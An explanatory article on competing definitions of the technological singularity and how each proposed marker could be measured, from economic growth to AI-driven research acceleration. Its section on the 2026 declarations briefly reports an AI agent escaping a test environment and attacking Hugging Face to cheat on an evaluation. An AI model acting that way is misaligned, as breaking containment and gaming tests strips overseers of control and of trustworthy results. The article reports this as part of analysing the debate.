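# Definitions of the technological singularity: the proposed markers and how each could be measured

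## One word with several meanings

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which technology starts to advance so fast that human affairs change fundamentally. Most people who write about it now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it. They mark the point in different ways: by machines that design better machines, by economic growth that keeps speeding up, by a date calculated from a long historical trend, or by intelligence beyond the human level. Each is a *marker*, meaning a quantity or event, with a threshold, that someone proposes as the sign that the singularity has begun or occurred.

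The choice of marker used to matter mainly to futurists and science-fiction writers. In 2026, several heads of AI and technology companies announced that the singularity had begun, which made it worth asking how they could tell.

### The declarations of 2026

In late July, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). The week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, answered a post about this and other advances with "We are in the Singularity." Neither man named a test for whether the singularity had arrived. In January, Musk had called it a point of no return at which AI accelerates and surpasses human intelligence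 (LaPresse, 2026), but he gave no way to check whether that point had passed. His reason in the summer was that AI is "already superhuman at many things" (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026), but computers were superhuman at arithmetic and chess long before 2026.

Altman has probably used "singularity" in more than one sense, since his statements conflict if the word has a single meaning. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." A year later he said he was in the singularity. Then, on a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said humanity was only "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026). In that interview he described full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors that in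 turn help to build the next ones, as something still to be started, and he asked for limits on how fast and how far it may go. By then he may have been using "singularity" to mean the completed version of that loop.

Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, did apply a test. In a letter to investors of 19 August, which both signed, they dated the beginning of the singularity to 1 January (Stripe, 2026). They cited "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the rate at which people start new firms. Kahn (2026), who collected the year's declarations in *Welcome to the singularity*, obtained some of Stripe's numbers. From January, incorporations through Atlas, a Stripe product for setting up companies in Delaware, more than doubled. New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% on the year before, and the median new customer of 2026 was earning 50% more than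 the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage.

These are real measurements, but they cover only Stripe's customers, and the Collisons concede that innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. The change looks smaller in the wider economy. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US Census data, which found that the number of one-person firms has risen 20% since 2025, while the number of new firms with several people has stayed roughly flat.

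*In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) defines the singularity as the point at which AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so much that people struggle to keep up. The text is a lecture that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave on 17 October at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. Clark supports this definition with a 1993 essay by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. His evidence is several cases from 2026: AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers used AI to design from scratch, and AI systems operating laboratory equipment. He adds that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

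The cases are good evidence that AI does science, which is the cause in Clark's definition. They don't measure the effect, a speed-up in science as a whole, and Clark himself expects most of that speed-up in the coming years. Mathematics comes closest to meeting his criterion already. Kahn reports that in October OpenAI posted 722 AI-written papers online, covering more than 370 open problems, and that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. Researchers could count a backlog of that kind.

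Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later he told Albergotti, who reported it in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (2026), that to him the word "means the era that we're in". He gave a more exact definition at Stanford the same week, in a conversation whose transcript McDowell (2026) published. There he described the singularity as the era around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full breadth of human mental abilities, which he expects in about 2030. He thinks people looking back in ten years will see that 2026 lay in the foothills. His marker is therefore AGI, which in his view has not arrived. He also admitted, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that his words were "a little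 bit provocative", because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. In the laboratories he had so far seen "soft self-improvement", meaning coding agents that make engineers more productive.

People who deny that the singularity has begun also use different tests. Brian Jackson, of the Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI would have to escape control, set its own goals and sustain itself. The OpenAI models had been pursuing a task that people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) hold that the term has one precise meaning with two conditions: the system repeatedly improves itself, and machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. They say the first condition is unmet because a model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while it runs, and people start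 every new training run. This condition is stricter than the ordinary sense of recursive self-improvement, which includes a model that helps build its successor even if its own weights never change. They also argue that human and machine intelligence do not lie on a single scale, so nobody can say which is greater. If they are right, their second condition can be neither met nor failed.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the AI critic Gary Marcus tries several definitions and argues that none has been met: employers are rehiring people, no age of abundance has come, people can still switch the systems off, humans have not merged with machines, and no AI yet does everything an expert can. He also complains that, as far as he knows, none of the chief executives has defined the word, which is a fair criticism of Altman but less fair of Hassabis.

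### From one remark to nine definitions

The term has been used loosely from the start. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann and recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology. That progress, he wrote, seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The remark combines two ideas, an acceleration and a break. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at x = 0.

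Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* quotes Ulam's passage and then lists nine later meanings of the term, with some of the people who held them.

| Meaning | What happens | Proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Flake |
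| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates smarter-than-human intelligence | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vernor Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Heylighen |
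| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Sornette, West |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops accelerating and begins to slow | Extropian FAQ, T. Modis |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinitely fast within a finite time | Few, if any |

Some of these overlap, and Sandberg notes that many writers, including Vinge, use several at once. He sees three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement in which capability rises faster and faster.

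Other meanings conflict. If technological growth began to slow next year, that would be evidence for the inflexion point and against accelerating change. (The Collisons' "inflection" is an upward bend in a trend, nearly the opposite of the inflexion point in the table.) Sandberg adds that any of the nine might happen to one small group or the whole economy, over days or centuries, and that writers differ on whether they mean a moment or a process.

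### Three schools and their conflict

Readers cannot tell from a list of meanings which ones are compatible. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the field into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The school of *accelerating change*, whose best-known advocate is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, holds that people expect about as much change as they have already lived through but will get more, because technological change feeds on itself. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

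Vinge's school, the *event horizon*, holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the past. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being as intelligent as it is, just as predicting the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue requires playing chess at its level.

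The *intelligence explosion* goes back to I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an ultraintelligent machine. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and capability surges until it reaches physical limits.

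Yudkowsky argues that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. Under the strong event-horizon claim, no such prediction is possible. The strong intelligence-explosion claim also conflicts with this prediction, because progress should run far ahead of the old curve after that arrival. These two strong claims also conflict with each other, although Yudkowsky does not say so explicitly, since a rapid ascent to superintelligence is itself a prediction about the time after the horizon.

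Most people avoid the contradiction because they hold only the core claims. These are hard to test, unlike the claims that conflict. "More change than people expect", for example, gives no number or date, so it is hard to say what observation would refute it.

### What a usable marker needs

Yudkowsky objected to some definitions, including the inflexion point, on the ground that a thesis needs premises and a conclusion as well as a definition. Measurement adds further requirements. The Collisons' test is a useful example because it meets more of them than most do.

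A marker needs a quantity with a stated unit and population, such as the number of firms Americans start each month. "The pace of science" can't serve as a marker until someone specifies what to count.

A marker also needs a threshold set before the data come in, or any unusual year will qualify. The Collisons wrote of "a huge increase" without saying how large the increase had to be. Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold.

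A test must also distinguish a lasting change from a passing one. Suppose a quantity runs 100, 102, 104, 130, 133, 135 over six years. Its growth rate rises from about 2% to 25%, then returns to about 2%. The level stays higher, but the faster growth lasts only one year, and someone who looked only at the fourth year would conclude that a new era had begun. The Collisons had little time to rule this out before proclaiming "day 119 of the singularity" at an event that Patrick Collison mentions in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*. Day 119 of 2026 was 29 April.

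Finally, some possible result has to count against the claim. The Collisons do not say whether a return to the old trend in the founding of firms in 2027 would mean that the singularity had ended or that it had never begun, so their claim is incomplete as a measurement. However, they are describing a decision about how to run a company, and it can be sensible to prepare for a change before anyone has established that it is happening.

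### Kinds of growth

Many proposed markers are statements about how something grows, and the differences are easiest to see in numbers.

*Linear growth* adds the same amount each year: 100, 110, 120, 130, 140. *Exponential growth* adds the same percentage, here 10%: 100, 110, 121, 133, 146. The two series are hard to tell apart at first, but the gap between them keeps growing. Exponential growth is fast, but the time a quantity takes to double stays the same.

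In *super-exponential growth*, the percentage growth rate keeps rising without limit. A series that starts at 100 and grows by 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% in successive years reaches 110, 132, 185 and 333. However long this pattern continues, the series has a finite value in every year.

A *finite-time singularity* is a definite date at which a quantity in a mathematical model becomes infinite. It arises, for instance, when each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the quantity starts at 100 and first doubles after eight years, it reaches 200 in year 8, 400 in year 12, 800 in year 14 and 1,600 in year 15. The doubling times 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ... add up to 16, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times before year 16, and the model breaks down at that point.

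Most of these cases fit the equation A' = kA^r, which is of a kind that Sandberg reviews. A is the level of technology or capability, A' is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant, and the *returns exponent* r sets how strongly the current level speeds up further improvement. Growth is linear when r = 0 and exponential when r = 1, and the model has a finite-time singularity for any r above 1. The series with the shrinking doubling times has r = 2 and k = 1/1,600. When r = 2, the reciprocal 1/A falls by k each year, so it goes from 1/100 to zero in 16 years, at which point A is infinite.

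Some growth theorists reject equations with r above 1, because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg replies that a model can describe growth well for a while and stop applying before the critical date. In that case, the infinity indicates a change of regime and should not be taken literally.

People can also mistake *logistic growth* for exponential growth, because it starts out almost exponential before levelling off at a ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000, the yearly figures might be 10, 20, 39, 77, 149, 275, 474, 724 and 924. Someone who had only the first four would report that the quantity doubles every year.

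### The economic quantities

The economic markers use these standard terms. *Output* is the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year, called real gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product for the world. *Hours worked* are the total hours of paid work in that year. *Labour productivity* is output divided by hours worked. *Total factor productivity* is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital (such as machines, buildings and software) do not account for. The *capital share* is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers.

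Output per hour can rise even when total factor productivity does not. For example, a company that buys each worker a second machine may get more output per hour, but total factor productivity rises only if output grows by more than the extra machines account for.

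## Machines that design better machines

A machine that can design a better machine is the marker with the clearest mechanism. If the better machine can do the same, progress can continue without human inventors.

### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the case in 1965 in a few sentences. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes them. Set out step by step, the argument runs:

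1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good only defines the ultraintelligent machine, so the argument also assumes that someone will build one. The step from there to better machines is sounder than it looks, because a machine built by people is the best that people can design, and a better designer should be able to improve on it. However, Good compares the machine with any single person, while large teams with a great many chips produce today's leading AI models. A machine might outperform each member of such a team but not the team as a whole. With enough chips,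 its owner could make up for that by running many copies.

The explosion is harder to defend. Ord points out that it relies on an idea only implicit in Good's text, that one AI creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. The first machine can design the second because it is better than people at design. But the third may be much harder to design, and Good's premises don't guarantee that the second machine can design it.

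### Chalmers's condition

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses AI for a machine of human-level intelligence, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents this. The last step depends on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

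The event Good described, a machine designing a better machine, cannot by itself be the marker of an explosion, because it can recur forever while intelligence levels off. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence rises almost elevenfold in 25 generations and keeps climbing. But the gains could shrink, which Chalmers thinks is one way the thesis could fail. If a 10% gain leads to only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, each machine still designs a better one, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point.

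Chalmers describes two other ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or design ability may not increase with intelligence, so that a system gets better at most intellectual tasks without getting better at AI research.

As a test, the thesis has a practical defect: nobody has an agreed scale on which one system is 10% more intelligent than another. Researchers therefore measure a substitute, the pace at which AI improves as AI takes over more of the research. (The returns exponent r expresses a similar condition as a number.)

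### Four thresholds with one name

Good's machine does the whole of the design work. People now use "recursive self-improvement" for at least four different thresholds:

- *Contribution*: AI does some of the work of AI research.
- *Majority*: AI does most of it.
- *Full automation*: AI does all of it, including the choice of what to work on.
- *Escalation*: each round of improvement is larger or quicker than the last.

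Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on the definition, and even a single company can use two. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and the company adds, "We are not there yet". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined the term in a September 2026 essay as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In his sense, it is already the main driver of recent advances.

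Escalation is separate from how much of the work AI does. AI could do half the work and still make each round quicker than the last. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a related point in criticising Anthropic's February risk report, saying the company had overlooked the possibility that AI research would speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. AI could also do all the work and gain less from each round than from the one before, as in Chalmers's case of shrinking gains.

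Whether each gain is "larger" than the last also depends on whether it is measured in absolute units or in percent. In ordinary exponential growth, gains increase in units but stay the same in percent, so someone who measures only in units could mistake it for escalation.

Ord deliberately uses a very broad definition, which applies whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it. The system may improve its own files or build an entirely new system. The gains may grow explosively, only multiply the speed of progress, or soon stop.

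The writer Eryk Salvaggio objects to the term "self-improvement" because it is unclear what the "self" is. When one Claude model helps build the next, the series of models improves, or perhaps the company does, including its staff and chips, but the older model stays the same. If the company is the "self", then self-improvement is not new, since engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades.

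Ord's definition avoids this difficulty because it includes a system that builds a different system. But it can't serve as a threshold, because his own examples of minor cases go back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks. The definition works well for his purpose, which is to name a process whose mathematics he wants to study. To use it as a marker, one would have to specify how much of the work AI must do or how much faster progress must become.

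### Once round the loop

Self-improvement can run through software, chip design or chip production, and the three loops turn at very different speeds.

In software, a model helps researchers think of changes to how they train models. It writes the code, runs small experiments and analyses the results. The researchers then combine the changes that worked, use them in a large training run, test the new model and give it to their colleagues, who use it for the next round. AI can speed up the coding and analysis, but the experiments and the training run still need chips and time. The *generation time*, the time one round takes, is now a matter of months. For example, Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

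Public release dates are a poor guide to this loop because, as Brinsa (2026) observes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a model can already be helping to shape its successor inside the company while the public knows only the previous generation. The date when most employees get access to a model is more useful.

AI helps chip designers lay out circuits and check them for errors. A factory then has to make the chips, and a data centre has to install them, before they can run a better AI. Fabrication alone takes months, so this loop would stay slower than the software loop even if AI cut the design work to a single day.

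For AI to improve itself through chip production, it would have to help people build more chip factories, chipmaking equipment and power stations. Much of that work is physical, so the feedback loop is complete only when machines can also do the construction and factory work. Each cycle takes years. An AI company can also use its revenue to buy more chips, and to an outside observer this looks much the same as AI helping to expand production. An assessment of self-improvement therefore has to separate the growth in chips from AI's help with the research.

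The loops reinforce one another. In models like those Ord reviews, AI labour equals computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling the efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Nearly all the evidence from 2026 concerns the software loop.

### What each measure captures

The *share of code written by AI* is the percentage of lines that AI wrote, which doesn't measure how much a team's output has grown. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day. If AI now writes 80 lines a day and people write 20, AI's share is 80% but output hasn't changed. If people still write 100 lines and AI adds 400, the share is again 80%, but output is five times as high. The share also can't rise much once it nears 100%, however much the models improve.

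The *share of changes that need no human* is the fraction of changes to the company's code that AI can complete from start to finish. This is closer to full automation, but it depends on company rules as well as AI's ability, since a manager may want a person involved in every change. It also gives correcting a spelling mistake the same weight as adding a new training method.

The *speed-up of researchers* is harder to define. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a hypothetical trade. AI speeds up a company's researchers fourfold if the company would be indifferent between keeping all its AI assistance and swapping it for employees who do four hours of work in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding.

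The *speed-up of capability growth* compares how fast models improve now with how fast they improved before AI helped much to develop them. This measure is the closest to Good's argument, but it mixes the effect of AI's help with the effects of everything else that has changed, such as the number of chips and staff.

A large gain on an early measure in this list can produce only a small gain on a later one. Suppose a research project takes ten days, five of them spent coding. If coding becomes ten times faster, it takes half a day and the whole project takes 5.5 days, so research is about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, research would be only twice as fast.

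That calculation assumes each project needs as much code as before. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, instead assumes that researchers use more code when it becomes easier to produce, for example to run experiments they would once have skipped. In his simplest model, where coding takes up half of research time, output rises with the square root of the amount of code.

| Coding becomes | Research speeds up, if each project needs the same code | Research speeds up, if researchers can use more code |
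|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 8 times faster | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 10 times faster | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times faster | 2.0 times | 10 times |

### Code at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released the coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. By August, Anthropic described the share as a "large majority" (Benzinga, 2026). AI has therefore passed the majority threshold for writing code at Anthropic, though writing code is only part of research.

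The amount of code has risen too. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and in October Clark put the increase at almost tenfold. These figures are evidence against the fixed-code assumption, which is that every project needs the same amount of code. If that were true and coding took half of research time, total code could at most double. Either researchers now use far more code for each piece of research, or a line of code is worth less than before.

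Anthropic concedes the second possibility, calling the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa estimates the size of the overstatement. If researchers really produced eight times as much code, they would be about 2.8 times as productive, and this barely changes if coding and other work are somewhat harder or easier to substitute for each other. But AI tends to write more lines than people do for the same function. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers' contributions were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, researchers are only about twice as productive. Researchers may also be writing code that is barely useful, or writing it because it is fun. Kwa's central estimate is about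 2.5, counting only the help from coding agents, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

Researchers give higher estimates when asked directly. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they could without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, and Redwood Research thought a fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

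There are good reasons to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of this to inexperience with the tools, which no longer applies at Anthropic. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In spring 2026, METR (2026) surveyed people separately about their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times.

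Controlled trials would give stronger evidence, but they have become hard to run. When METR (2026) tried again, developers were reluctant to submit tasks they might have to do without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps them most, the trial will underestimate AI's effect.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

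The best evidence on capability growth comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with a workload equal to roughly two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

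Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR added that it would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The published part of the evidence is an index that combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Anthropic keeps its own version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. The method places models and tests on one scale, so a model gets a score even if it has taken only some of the tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for a change of pace, analysts fit one straight line to the earlier scores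 and another to the later scores, then divide the later slope by the earlier one. If scores rose by 10 points a year and then by 19, the ratio is 1.9.

METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so that one year brought about two years' worth of its earlier progress. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of scale adds more uncertainty, because an index point has no natural size. Assuming a different spread of difficulty among the tasks stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others, and the resulting ratio can range from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

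When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. Newer models that Anthropic has not released stayed on the steeper trend, which makes a single jump less likely.

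METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. The evidence that AI caused the acceleration is much weaker than the evidence that the acceleration happened. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

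Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it might not have given readers a clear answer. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

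The assessment gives a different result for each threshold. AI contributes to research at Anthropic, probably a great deal. The research is not fully automated. METR wrote that AI cannot yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life". It is still unclear whether progress is escalating. A doubling is one change of slope, whereas escalation would be a series of them, such as 10 points a year, then 19, then 36. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that is a forecast, not a measurement.

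### A threshold set in advance

Anthropic is unusual in having set a numerical threshold in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives its two conditions. Capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI's automation of the research rather than more chips or other inputs.

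People still disagreed about when Anthropic had crossed the threshold of 2. In August, the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a value above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When Anthropic filed to go public in the autumn, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In November, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, interpreted the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already met it. The speedup can't be measured precisely enough to tell 1.9 from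 2.1.

Cotra also explains how researchers could be ten times faster while models improve only twice as fast. Models improve through better software and more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of the growth and only software speeds up, software progress must triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Software progress depends on both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate of the required speedup to roughly ten times.

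In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. This is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but the match is weak support for either number. The staff voted with emoji, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's figure rests on several assumptions. Kwa considers the narrower question of how much faster research itself becomes, leaving out training compute and the growing difficulty of ideas. He cites a formula in which researchers need to be only 3.5 times faster for research speed to double.

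### Steady growth at Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

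Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use AI to write most of their code, but only Anthropic measured a clear acceleration, so the share of code written by AI is a poor predictor of faster progress. Both findings may be right, because the companies use different indexes, and METR noted that Anthropic had gone through a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes its later growth look faster. The ratio for all developers, 1.4, is between the two companies' results.

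Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, seemed to contradict his company in an interview that appeared on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He may have meant only that AI contributes to the work, which is consistent with the October finding. The headline also concerns the speed of releases, and a company can release models faster by bringing out smaller improvements more often, while its capability index climbs at the old rate. The pace of improvement may also have picked up in the autumn, but nobody outside the company has the data to show it.

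### Can AI choose the experiments?

Deciding which experiments are worth running and what their results mean is the part of the work that people have kept longest. If AI could not do this, full automation would be impossible, and human judgement would limit how quickly machines could design better machines.

AI is already very good at carrying out a well-defined experiment. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up some code that trains a small AI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52 times, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic also had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about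 a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

To test judgement more directly, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had done better. It favoured Opus 4.5 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. The improvement between models is informative, but the win rates do not show that the models have better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

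Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) designed a fairer comparison in *TasteVal*, which uses eight open-ended AI research tasks. Participants design experiments and draw conclusions, but the same coding agent runs everyone's experiments, so coding skill cannot decide the result. They compared each model with the best attempt by any of 24 experts on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 needed a little under half as much computing power for experiments as the best expert to make the same progress, which made it 2.3 times as efficient. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which would put the leading model of that month at roughly a quarter of the best expert's level.

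If these results hold in large projects, they could affect the shortage of chips for experiments as well as the human role. Faster coding does little for a company short of chips, but a model that learns more from each experiment would ease the shortage. However, eight tasks are a small sample, and the organisers chose the questions. In a laboratory, someone must also decide which questions to ask, often without knowing for months whether the choice was right. A test of that ability would have to follow whole research programmes, so it would take about as long as they do.

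## When self-improvement runs away

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Progress might settle at that higher pace, or each improvement might bring the next one sooner, so that the pace keeps rising. In 2013, Yudkowsky described this as a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking power a mind gets back when it spends its thinking power on making better minds. Models borrowed from economics reduce the question to a single number, with a threshold at 1.

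### Below, at and above 1

If capability A follows the equation A' = kA^r, its proportional growth rate is A'/A = kA^(r − 1). As capability rises, this rate falls if the returns exponent r is below 1, stays the same if r equals 1, and rises if r is above 1, which leads to a singularity in finite time.

Suppose A starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 0.69 a year, which would double it every year if the rate stayed constant.

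| After | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 years | 3.4 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 years | 9.0 | 16 | 55 |
| 6 years | 20 | 63 | 6,600 |
| 7 years | 29 | 125 | 22 million |
| 8 years | 41 | 250 | no value |

For r = 1.2, the curve reaches its asymptote, where A is infinite, after 1/(0.69 × 0.2) years, or about 7.2 years. The first doubling takes a little over eleven months, and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before. For r = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and A takes almost 22 years to reach 1,000.

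After one year, however, the three values are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. Nobody can measure AI capability precisely enough to tell these apart, so an observer would need either several years of data or a way to estimate r from its causes.

### Where the exponent comes from

The usual way to estimate r starts from an equation for research in general, which the economist Charles I. Jones proposed in 1995:

A' = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

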